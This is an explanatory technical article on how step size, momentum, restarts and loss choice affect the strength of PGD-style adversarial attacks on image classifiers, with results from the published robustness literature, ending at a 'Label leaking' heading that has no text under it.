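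Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, reduced this kind of oscillation by drawing a new random step size between 0 and 2α for each pixel at every step. The average step size is still α, but the pixels no longer all move by the same amount, so the attack is less likely to return to exactly the same point. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 20 steps of ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 47.04%, and 20 steps with random sizes reduced it to 45.92%.

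### Momentum, Adam and shrinking steps

Even a moderate fixed step can keep the attack from settling on a maximum inside the box. Suppose the loss depends on a single value and peaks at 0.5. Starting from 0 with α = 0.4, the attack moves to 0.4, then 0.8, then back to 0.4, and never gets closer to the peak than 0.1. This doesn't happen when the maximum is at a corner, because clipping holds each value on its edge. To settle on a maximum inside the box, the attacker has to shrink the steps over time.

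Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. In the version by Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, the attacker keeps a running total m, which starts at zero, and moves in the direction of its signs:

m ← μm + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

x′ ← x′ + α · sign(m)

Here μ sets how much of the old total carries over, and setting μ = 0 gives the basic iterative method. Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, gives every gradient the same weight.

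Momentum with μ = 1 breaks the cycle that steps of 0.6 produced in the two-pixel example. At (0.6, 0.6) the gradient is (−0.2, −0.7), so plain PGD steps back to (0, 0). With momentum, the running total is (0.44, −0.44). Its u component is still positive, so the attack moves to (1, 0) and reaches the maximum in two more steps.

Dong and colleagues added momentum to steady the attack's direction and help it escape poor local maxima. On four ordinary ImageNet networks that the attacker could see in full, the attack already succeeded 98.6% to 100% of the time without momentum, and adding it changed no result by more than 0.1 percentage points. Momentum greatly improved the success rate on networks the attacker could not see.

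Adam, a popular algorithm for training networks, combines momentum with a separate step size for each value. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If it used only the current gradient instead of running averages, it would divide each gradient entry by its absolute value, which leaves only the sign. PGD's signed step is therefore close to Adam without the averaging. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses Adam itself to look for a small perturbation that changes the label, rather than the worst perturbation in a fixed box.

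Tao and colleagues point out that signed steps may fail to converge even on problems with a single peak. They propose a related method that scales each value's step by its past momentum and prove that it converges on such problems. A neural network's loss can have many peaks, so the proof does not guarantee that the method finds the worst perturbation in the box.

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein developed for AutoAttack, adjusts the step size according to the attack's progress. It starts with α = 2ε to explore the box and checks its progress at fixed points. In a 100-step run, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

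- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

After each halving, the attack returns to the best point it has found. It also uses mild momentum, adding a quarter of the previous move to three quarters of the new one. The halving rule alone would end the cycle between corners in the two-pixel example. After two halvings, the step is 0.5 and the best point so far is still (0, 0), from which the attack reaches the maximum in four steps.

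Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended networks. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. The most consistent was ε/4 with momentum, which left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD beat all six versions on 32 of the 43 networks. On most of the other 11, the largest step, 2ε, worked best because the defences made the local gradient misleading.

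## How does attack success grow with the number of steps?

Attack success usually rises steeply over the first few steps and then levels off. On one well-studied adversarially trained network, a one-step attack lowers accuracy about three quarters as much as a 20-step attack. On similar networks, going from 100 steps to 1,000 changes the outcome for only a few images in 10,000. But attacks on some networks need far more steps, and success at any number of steps also depends on the step size and on the loss the attacker tries to increase.

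### Undefended ImageNet networks

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, using 1,000 test images and a budget of 16 brightness levels. They compared FGSM with two iterated attacks, each taking 20 steps of one level. The table gives the top-1 error, the share of images whose highest-scoring label is wrong, and the top-5 error, the share whose correct label is not among the five highest-scoring.

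| Attack | Gradients | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 65% | 46% |
| Basic iterative method | 20 | 78% | 76% |
| Iterated attack towards the least likely class | 20 | 100% | 94% |

Three other Inception networks gave similar results, with top-1 error rates of 62% to 70% for FGSM, 73% to 79% for the basic iterative method, and 99% to 100% for the iterated least-likely-class attack. These rates include images that the networks mislabel without any attack, roughly 22% of the total.

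Iterating FGSM raised the top-1 error by 13 points and the top-5 error by 30 points. The correct class was in second to fifth place for 19% of the images after one step, but for only 2% after 20 steps. The iterated attack left the correct class in first place for 22% of the images and pushed it out of the top five for nearly all the rest.

Damaging perturbations existed for nearly all of those 22%, because the least-likely-class attack found them with the same budget and the same number of steps. The difference between 78% and 100% comes from the attacker's objective. To see how much iteration adds under each objective, one can compare the one-step and many-step versions of the same attack. Kurakin and colleagues measured the accuracy of undefended Inception v3 networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

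| Budget ε, in levels | Steps when iterated | FGSM, one step | FGSM, iterated | Least likely class, one step | Least likely class, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 40.7% | 31.4% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 5 | 39.0% | 28.1% | 27.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 10 | 37.9% | 26.4% | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 20 | 36.7% | 25.9% | 29.5% | 0.7% |

At a perturbation budget of 16, taking multiple steps instead of one lowered accuracy by 28.8 points when the attacker aimed at the least likely class, and by about 11 points when the attacker raised the ordinary loss. The second figure is approximate because the one-step FGSM results come from a network at an earlier stage of training.

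The number of steps rises with the budget in this experiment, so the table does not show the effect of extra steps at a fixed budget. The one-step columns do show that a larger budget helped the attacker little without more steps. Making the budget eight times larger lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points with a single step towards the least likely class, compared with 22.6 points with iteration.

The gradients suggest one reason why the two objectives behave so differently. To raise the probability of a target class t, the attacker follows

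∇ log p_t = ∇z_t − (the sum, over every class i, of p_i ∇z_i)

When the network is confident in the correct class y, the gradient of the log-probability of the target class t is close to ∇z_t − ∇z_y, which gives the attacker a strong signal towards one fixed class. The gradient of the ordinary loss nearly vanishes on the same images, which may explain why the untargeted attack failed completely on some of them. But this explanation is uncertain, because Kurakin and colleagues normally trained Inception v3 with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence.

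The untargeted loss does not fail like this on every undefended network. Doldo and colleagues found the median of three steps on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, using the same loss, budget and step size that left Inception v3 with 28.1% accuracy after five steps.

### Adversarially trained networks

Mądry and colleagues measured their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under attacks of increasing length, all with a budget of 8 levels:

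| Attack | Gradients | Robust accuracy | Further points lost | Share of total damage | Points lost per extra gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.3% | – | – | – |
| FGSM | 1 | 56.1% | 31.2 | 75% | 31.2 |
| PGD-7 | 7 | 50.0% | 6.1 | 15% | 1.0 |
| PGD-20 | 20 | 45.8% | 4.2 | 10% | 0.3 |

FGSM moves each value by all 8 levels at once, whereas each PGD step here moves it by 2, so FGSM is not the same as the first step of PGD. The 75% is therefore a comparison of a complete one-gradient attack with a complete 20-gradient attack. It is also an upper limit on FGSM's share, since a stronger attack than PGD-20 would increase the total damage but not FGSM's part.

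FGSM's share of the accuracy drop was smaller on MNIST, where the perturbation budget is much larger. FGSM lowered the network's accuracy to 95.6%, PGD-40 to 93.2%, and PGD-100 to 91.8%. FGSM thus achieved 46% of the drop caused by PGD-100, and increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 still accounted for 20%.

Newer networks show the same flattening. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard PGD adversarial training and reported the average of three training runs. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) gives a longer curve for another network with standard adversarial training. Results for attacks of hundreds of steps appear in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) and in *MemLoss* (2025), which reuses old adversarial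 examples during training.

| Source | Steps | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and Yao | 10, 20, 50 | 48.35%, 46.74%, 46.31% |
| *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off* | 10, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 44.83%, 43.00%, 42.83%, 42.81%, 42.81% |
| Addepalli and colleagues | 100, 1,000 | 53.92%, 53.87% |
| *MemLoss* | 500, 1,000 | 52.10%, 52.10% |

Each row describes a different network, so only the changes within a row show the effect of adding steps. In Pan and Yao's results, going from 10 to 20 steps lowered accuracy by 1.61 percentage points, and the next 30 steps lowered it by another 0.43. On the network that Addepalli and colleagues tested, 900 extra steps lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, or five images in 10,000.

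Attack success does not appear to take more steps to level off on harder datasets. Between 10 and 50 steps, accuracy in Pan and Yao's tests fell only from 26.68% to 25.82% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 23.36% to 22.78% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

### How quickly individual images fail

Doldo and colleagues counted the steps an attack needed to fool twelve robust networks from RobustBench on each image. Five of the networks were for full-size ImageNet. The attack started from the original image and took up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. On the ImageNet networks, successful attacks took a median of 3 steps and a mean of less than 4.

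Three steps of ε/4 can change a pixel value by at most 3 levels, and the budget ε allows 4. At least half of the images that fooled the classifier therefore did so before any pixel value had changed by the full budget.

On a robust ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, the 1,000-step attack computed 29.1 million gradients for the 50,000 validation images. About 99.9% of those gradients were for images on which the attack never succeeded.

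Durgule found a wider spread of failure times on small Fashion-MNIST networks. The undefended network typically failed on an image at the first step, while failures on the adversarially trained networks were spread over the 20 steps. The average loss curves looked similar on adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy, so the shape of a loss curve is a poor indicator of a network's robustness.

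### Why the curve flattens

At any point in the box, the straight-line prediction shows how much the attacker can still gain. Let r_i be the distance that value i can still move in the direction of its gradient before it reaches a limit. Then

predicted gain still available = |g_1| r_1 + … + |g_n| r_n

Ignoring the limits of the valid brightness range, every distance r_i equals ε at the original image, and the formula gives FGSM's predicted gain, ε‖g‖₁. Each step shrinks these distances by moving values towards the edges of their allowed ranges. With steps of ε/4, a value whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the edge after four steps from the centre, or after at most eight from the opposite edge. It then adds nothing to the predicted gain, because clipping undoes every further move.

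If all the values are at the edge and their gradients point outwards, the predicted gain is zero and the attack has reached a local maximum. This happens at the corner (1, −1) in the two-pixel example. The gradient there, (3, −1.5), is large, but both pixels have already moved as far as they can in its direction.

In a real network, most values settle at their limits while a minority keep moving back and forth. Doldo and colleagues recorded a run on a CIFAR-10 network in which the attack eventually alternated between two images. The cosine similarity between the signs of successive gradients was about 0.7. For lists of +1s and −1s, the cosine is the share of entries that agree minus the share that disagree, so about 85% of the signs stayed the same and 15% flipped at each step. The values whose gradient signs stayed the same must have been at their limits, while the other 15% moved one step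 in and then one step back out.

Once PGD returns exactly to an earlier image, it computes the same gradient and repeats the same moves, so further steps cannot change the result. Doldo and colleagues therefore stopped the attack early, which reduced the number of gradients computed by about 90% or more on four of the five ImageNet networks and did not change the measured robust accuracy. On those four, half of the images that survived the attack had entered a cycle within 72 to 88 steps. On the fifth, a vision transformer with a convolutional first stage, the median was 578 steps.

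On two CIFAR-100 networks, the attack had not entered a cycle after 1,000 steps for most surviving images. Even so, doubling the limit from 500 steps to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.09 points on seven CIFAR networks, including these two.

Stronger perturbations may still exist when more steps no longer raise an attack's success rate. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The loss tended to level off at every step size, but Auto-PGD, which shrinks its steps during the attack, reached a higher loss on the same networks. Similarly, Pan and Yao's network had 46.31% accuracy under PGD-50 but 44.33% under AutoAttack.

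### Networks that need many more steps

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compares 10-step and 100-step PGD on 42 image encoders, each with five starting points per image. The perturbation budget was only 0.375/255, about a twentieth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The longer attack lowered accuracy by a further 27.7 points on ViT-B/16 and 27.0 points on Swin-Small, two vision transformers of different designs, so a 10-step test would greatly overstate the robustness of these networks.

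The architecture alone does not explain the drop. A second ViT-B/16, trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, lost only 1.7 points between 10 and 100 steps. EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network, lost 1.8.

A defence can also increase the number of steps an attack needs. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 defence that combined several small networks and whose published robust accuracy was 48.4% at a budget of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale. Tripling the attack's step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Raising the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Even the 250-step result overestimated the defence's robustness, since adding a different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, eventually reduced accuracy to 0%.

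Doldo and colleagues note that, on ordinary adversarially trained networks, some images need thousands of steps before the network mislabels them. These images make up a small part of the test set, so they barely affect the average success rate.

More steps can make an attack weaker. *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense* (2019) tested ImageNet networks with defences that smooth the image or the network's internal signals during classification. As the attack grew from 1 step to 100, the defended networks' accuracy first fell and then recovered, while accuracy without a defence fell and stayed low.

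An attacker who tests every intermediate image on the defended network and keeps the most damaging one cannot do worse by taking more steps. The recovery therefore means that the later steps were improving something other than success against that network. The attacker may have computed the gradients without the smoothing, in which case a longer attack would fit the undefended network more and more closely.

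### Why step counts alone are not comparable

The number of steps in a label such as "PGD-40" does not determine how far the attack can move a pixel value, because that also depends on the step size. Relative to the perturbation budget, the 7-step CIFAR-10 attack of Mądry and colleagues could move a pixel value further than their 40-step MNIST attack. Croce and Hein call it misleading to judge an attack's strength by its number of iterations.

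*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) found that some standard step sizes left the perturbation well short of the edge of the allowed region. If T steps point in unrelated directions, the distance covered grows only as √T, so the paper makes the step size proportional to ε/√T. Ignoring constant factors, 100 steps would each have size ε/10, rather than ε/100, the minimum needed to reach the edge when all steps point the same way.

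The attacker's loss can matter more than the number of steps or their size. The Carlini–Wagner loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. In Croce and Hein's comparison of attacks on 43 defended networks, switching the most consistent version of PGD from cross-entropy to this loss reduced average robust accuracy by 4.42 points, without computing more gradients. By comparison, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 or more reduced accuracy by about 2 points in the CIFAR-10 results above.

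Neither the Carlini–Wagner loss nor cross-entropy is always better for the attacker. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 30 steps with the Carlini–Wagner loss left 46.8% accuracy, while 20 steps with cross-entropy left 45.8%.

In an extreme case, the loss can make the number of steps almost irrelevant. Croce and Hein ran 100 PGD steps with the cross-entropy loss on a CIFAR-10 defence whose class scores were so large that nearly every gradient entry was rounded to zero, which made the attack ineffective. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any predicted label, and the same 100 steps then found many more failures.

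## Is it better to take more steps or to restart from more points?

An attacker who can compute a fixed number of gradients should first make each run long enough for the loss to level off, and only then use the remaining gradients for restarts. How much restarts help depends on the network. On a well-studied MNIST network, ten random starts find failures that a much longer single run misses. On the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks described here, going from one full-length run to ten changes robust accuracy by half a percentage point or less. When neither more steps nor more restarts help, switching to a different loss often reveals more failures.

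Restarts can run in parallel, an advantage that a gradient count doesn't measure. Ten independent runs can proceed at the same time on ten processors, but each step within a run has to wait for the previous one.

### Steps and restarts on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST network with two run lengths and two numbers of random starts, at a budget of 0.3:

| Steps per run | Random starts | Gradients per image | Robust accuracy |
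|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Going from 1 start to 20 lowered accuracy by 2.8 points with 40-step runs and by 2.5 points with 100-step runs. Going from 40 steps to 100 lowered it by 1.4 points with 1 start and by 1.1 points with 20. Each change kept most of its effect when the attack already included the other.

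Each attack in the table uses a different number of gradients, so the table doesn't show whether extra steps or extra starts are the better use of them. The 60 extra steps removed 1.4 points for 60 gradients, and the 19 extra starts removed 2.8 points for 760. The extra steps removed about six times as much per gradient, but this ratio overstates their advantage because the first few extra steps or starts tend to help the most. The 40-step attack also used very small steps, which added up to only 1.33ε. If the 100-step attack kept the same step size, some of its gain came from being able to move each pixel further.

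### The chance that another run succeeds

Suppose that one run from a random point fools the network on a particular image with probability p. The probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, ten runs succeed 65% of the time and 50 runs succeed 99.5% of the time.

Different images have different values of p, so the success rate on a test set is the average of this expression over the images. Putting the average p into the formula instead can greatly overestimate the success rate. In the MNIST grid, a single 40-step run succeeded on 5.7% of correctly classified images. If every image had p = 0.057, 20 runs would succeed on 69% of them, and robust accuracy would fall to about 31%. The measured robust accuracy was 90.4%. Therefore, p must be close to 0 for most images, and restarts help only on the few images where p is not close to 0 or 1.

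Each new run can add a success only on images where every earlier run failed, and a growing share of those images have a small p. The average gain therefore shrinks with every restart, which makes it possible to estimate unpublished results for intermediate numbers of restarts.

### Comparisons at similar cost

In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) say it is unclear how to trade off steps against restarts when computation is limited. As a rule of thumb, they suggest tuning the step size, loss and optimiser with a single start, then using any remaining computation for restarts.

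On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the evidence slightly favours taking more steps. Chiang and colleagues measured 45.29% accuracy after one run of 100 steps and 45.21% after ten runs of 20 steps, which can take twice as many gradients. Five runs of 20 steps would take the same number of gradients as the long run. One 20-step run left 47.04% accuracy, and each further run lowers accuracy by less than the one before, so five should leave between 45.2% and 46.2%. The long run's result is close to the lower end of that range, where the attack is stronger.

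For MNIST, the closest comparison comes from two papers that attacked the same public networks, using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, ran PGD for 150 steps with the cross-entropy loss and a step size of ε/10. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, ran it for 500 steps and picked the best loss and step size for each network. The table gives robust accuracy after 1, 10 and 100 random starts, or after 1 and 10 on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet:

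| Adversarially trained network | 150 steps (Croce and Hein) | 500 steps, tuned (Matyasko and Chau) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 91.3%, 88.3%, 87.6% | 91.4%, 88.5%, 87.6% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.35 | 32.1%, 19.3%, 13.8% | 26.8%, 14.0%, 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 30.5%, 30.0%, 29.6% | 24.2%, 23.8%, 23.6% |
| Restricted ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 45.4%, 45.4% | 47.3%, 47.3% |

At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, restarting used gradients more effectively than taking more steps. Three runs of 150 steps use 450 gradients and, by the same reasoning as before, should leave at most about 90.6% accuracy. One run of 500 steps left 91.4%, even though it had the advantage of tuning. The difference is only about eight images in 1,000.

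Restarts mattered much more at 0.35, above the budget the network was trained to withstand. Ten starts lowered accuracy by about 13 points in both papers. Longer runs also did well at this budget. Ten tuned runs of 500 steps left accuracy at 14.0%, almost the same as 100 untuned runs of 150 steps, using a third as many gradients. The papers don't separate the effect of the extra steps from that of the tuning.

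On CIFAR-10, tuning the attack lowered accuracy far more than restarting it did. Increasing the number of starts from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in the untuned attack. A single tuned run using 500 gradients left accuracy 5.4 points lower than 100 untuned runs using 15,000 gradients in total. On Restricted ImageNet, ten starts revealed no more failures than one.

Randomness within a run can replace some restarts. With the random step sizes that Chiang and colleagues introduced, 100 steps reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.20%, matching ten ordinary runs of 20 steps with half as many steps in total. On MNIST, 100 steps of random size reduced accuracy to 91.68%, a slightly stronger attack than 500 steps of fixed size, which reduced it to 91.91%.

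### Distant maxima with similar losses

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing every run until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

Two final images from different runs were typically about as far apart as two random points in the box, and the angle between their perturbations was close to 90°. The box therefore contains many separate local maxima of nearly the same height.

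This explains why restarts help on so few images. They matter only when the range of final losses includes the level at which the label changes. If the whole range is above that level, the first run already succeeds, and if the whole range is below it, another thousand runs will probably fail too.

If the final loss is normally distributed across runs and the label changes at one standard deviation above the average, 20 runs have a 97% chance of at least one success. At two standard deviations the chance is 37%, and at three it is under 3%. At five, the attacker would need about 2.4 million runs for a 50% chance.

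Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this clustering that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist. The conjecture held up fairly well for their own networks. Gowal and colleagues later lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from 45.8% to 44.03% and the accuracy of the MNIST network from 89.3% to 88.21%.

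### One hundred pairs of pixels

Extending the two-pixel example from the explanation of PGD to an image with 100 separate pairs of pixels shows why independent guesses fall so far behind sequential steps when many pixels matter. Each pair contributes u + 0.5v − 2uv to the loss, with u and v between −1 and 1, and no pair affects another. One pair can contribute at most 2.5, so the highest possible total is 250.

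Suppose the attacker picks a random starting point, computes one gradient and takes a signed step as wide as the box, which puts every pixel at one of its limits. For each pair, the possible results are:

| Corner (u, v) | Contribution to the loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | 15/32 |
| (1, −1) | 2.5 | 9/32 |
| (−1, 1) | 1.5 | 5/32 |
| (−1, −1) | −3.5 | 3/32 |

The average contribution is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 1.8. For 100 independent pairs, the average total is 37.5. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of pairs, so it is about 18.

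Taking the best of many such attempts helps slowly. For k independent scores that are roughly normal, with standard deviation σ, the best is approximately

mean + σ√(2 ln k)

By this formula, the best score is three standard deviations above the mean after about 90 attempts, four after 3,000 and five after 270,000. The formula somewhat overestimates the best score at these sizes. For 1,000 normal scores, it gives 3.72 standard deviations above the mean, while the true average is 3.24. The table uses the more accurate values.

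| Attack on the 100 pairs | Gradients | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| One full-width step from a random start, on average | 1 | 37.5 |
| Best of 5 such steps | 5 | about 58 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | about 96 |
| Best of 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 125 |
| Five steps of 0.4 from the centre | 5 | 250 |

When both use five gradients, the sequential attack reaches more than four times the loss of the independent attempts. Each new gradient has a separate entry for every pixel, so the attacker can correct all 100 pairs at once. An independent attempt uses nothing from the previous ones, so it has to get every pair right by chance. The probability that one random full-width step puts all 100 pairs at their best corner is (9/32)^100, or about 1 in 10^55.

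The advantage comes entirely from the term −2uv, which makes the best direction for one pixel depend on the other. Without it, the loss is linear with a maximum of 150, and a single full-width step from any starting point reaches that maximum, so more steps or restarts can't increase the loss further. Adversarially trained networks are much closer to this linear case than the example is, which is why a single step against them achieves most of what a multi-step attack can.

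The same example produces the clustering that Mądry and colleagues observed. With very small steps, a run from a random point takes each pair to its higher maximum of 2.5 with probability 62%, and to its lower maximum of 1.5 otherwise. The total loss at the end is 150 plus the number of pairs that reached the higher maximum. The 2^100 local maxima have losses ranging from 150 to 250, but the runs end at about 212 on average, with a standard deviation of only 5. The perturbations from two runs are typically about 87° apart.

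The best of 100,000 such runs would reach only a little over 230. The true maximum is 250, but an attacker who saw such tightly clustered results might conclude that nothing much higher existed. A run from the centre reaches 250 only because the centre happens to lie on the right side of the dividing line for every pair. Clustered results are good evidence that more restarts of the same attack will add little, but much weaker evidence that they have found the highest loss in the box.

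### Changing the objective

When all runs of an attack end at similar losses, the attacker can change the loss that the runs maximize. With an untargeted loss, the starting point often determines which wrong class a run approaches, and there may be no allowed perturbation that makes the classifier predict that class.

Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with an "image" consisting of a single number and a linear classifier with three classes. Increasing the number raises the score of class 1, but not enough to overtake the correct class within the budget. Decreasing it raises the score of class 2 enough to overtake the correct class. An attacker who tries to increase the gap between the best wrong score and the correct score will increase the number from half of the starting points, which fails, and decrease it from the other half, which succeeds. At least one of two random starts therefore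 succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 75%. In a harder version, two starts succeed only 25% of the time.

Restarts matter here even though every class score is linear. The loss uses the wrong class with the highest score, so it has a separate maximum at each end of the range.

The solution is to target each wrong class in turn. In MultiTargeted, the version by Gowal and colleagues, each run increases the score of a different wrong class relative to the correct class. Taking one step for each wrong class is exact for linear classifiers, and MultiTargeted extends this method to PGD, so two runs are certain to succeed in the example.

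Another test used a million random linear classifiers with three classes. With two starts, ordinary PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs for which a damaging perturbation existed, and MultiTargeted succeeded on all of them. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, ordinary PGD's success rate fell to 92.39%. Few wrong classes are usually reachable on a robust network, so this weakness matters most on the networks that are hardest to attack.

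This guarantee does not hold for deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary PGD does better. On the MNIST network, accuracy was 88.21% under their tuned ordinary attack and 88.36% under MultiTargeted. On the CIFAR-10 network, however, MultiTargeted produced the 44.03% result. With 1,000 classes, trying every target takes a lot of computation, so the attacker can restrict the targets to the wrong classes with the highest scores.

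Very large class scores can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero, as in the CIFAR-10 defence described earlier. To avoid this, Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which does not depend on the scale of the scores. If z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores, then

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

If the correct class has a score of 5 and the next two classes have 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the loss. The loss becomes positive exactly when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

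On their 43 defended networks, changing the loss lowered average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD from 54.00% with cross-entropy to 49.46% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss. On individual networks, the Carlini–Wagner loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. The adaptive step size contributed less than the change of loss. With the DLR loss, the most consistent version of fixed-step PGD left average robust accuracy at 50.47%, about two points higher than Auto-PGD did.

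Adaptive step sizes make long runs more worthwhile. When Croce and Hein gave Auto-PGD more steps, it kept its step size large for longer before focusing on one area. The loss rose more slowly at first than in shorter runs but ended higher.

The attacker can also change the loss during a run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) splits a PGD run into stages. Each stage starts where the previous one stopped but uses a different loss. For example, the first half may use cross-entropy and the second half the Carlini–Wagner loss. This requires no extra gradient computations, and a point where one loss has levelled off may still have a useful slope under the other.

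The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. At each step, the attacker uses gradients to approximate the boundary between two classes as a flat surface, then moves the image towards that surface while also pulling it towards the original. After crossing the boundary, the attacker moves the image a tenth of the way back to the original and continues searching for a closer crossing.

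On the CIFAR-10 network in the earlier table, one FAB run left 23.8% accuracy at 8/255, while 100 untuned PGD runs left 29.6%. Croce and Hein gave each PGD run 1.5 times as many steps as a FAB run to equalise the number of passes through the network. Matyasko and Chau instead count one backward pass per class at every FAB step, so a FAB run would take several times more computation than a PGD run, but still far less than 100 PGD runs. However, a single tuned PGD run left 24.2%, so most of FAB's advantage on this network came from the PGD attack's poor settings.

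### How AutoAttack combines them

The four attacks in AutoAttack cover several objectives:

| Attack | Objective | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | Cross-entropy | 1 | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | DLR loss towards one wrong class | 9, each with a different target | 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | Smallest perturbation across the boundary with one wrong class | 9, each with a different target | 100 steps |
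| Square Attack | Search using only the network's outputs | 1 | 5,000 queries |

On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, which takes 1,900 gradients and 5,000 queries without gradients. Croce and Hein use nearly all of the gradients to attack different targets, and none to repeat the same attack from another random point. Square Attack makes the 5,000 queries as a check for cases where the gradients are misleading.

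On Pan and Yao's PGD-trained network, accuracy had almost stopped falling by 50 PGD steps, but AutoAttack lowered it by a further 1.98 points, from 46.31% to 44.33%. AutoAttack computes up to 38 times as many gradients as PGD-50. However, extra steps and restarts of ordinary PGD usually lower accuracy by less than a point on comparable CIFAR-10 networks, so AutoAttack's variety of objectives probably accounts for most of the difference.

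The gap was larger for some other training methods in the same benchmark, and large enough to change their ranking. A network trained with LIET, a fast method that leaves out label information when it creates the attacked images, had 55.97% accuracy under PGD-50 but 49.99% under AutoAttack. A network trained against PGD, with its weights averaged over the course of training, had 54.17% and 50.49%. The LIET network was 1.8 points ahead under PGD-50 but 0.5 points behind under AutoAttack. Its accuracy had fallen by only 0.15 points between 20 and 50 PGD steps, and this small change did not indicate that it would be six points lower under AutoAttack.

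## Why do some networks resist one step but fall to many?

A network can resist a single-step attack without being robust if its gradient at the original image points away from the perturbations that would fool it. Researchers call this gradient masking. Those perturbations are still within the allowed perturbation size, and an attacker who computes more gradients a short distance from the image usually finds them. Training on single-step examples can cause gradient masking, because a network can lower its training loss by making the attack weaker instead of becoming robust.

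### A network trained on single-step examples

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with single-step examples. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with attacked versions, using one step towards the least likely class and a random budget of up to 16 levels. The table compares its accuracy with that of an ordinary network, under the same attack with one step and with many:

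| Budget ε, in levels | One step, ordinary network | One step, single-step training | Iterated, ordinary network | Iterated, single-step training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 73.5% | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 74.0% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 74.5% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

At a perturbation budget of 16, single-step training raised accuracy by 44.4 points under the single-step attack but by only 0.8 points under the iterated one. In another comparison, which used iterated FGSM, the network with single-step training was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (23.2% versus 25.9%).

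Training with steps towards the least likely class also protected the network against the other single-step attacks that Kurakin and colleagues tried, so the network had not just memorised one kind of perturbation. Those attacks all use a single gradient computed at the original image, which suggests that training changed something about that gradient.

### Label leaking

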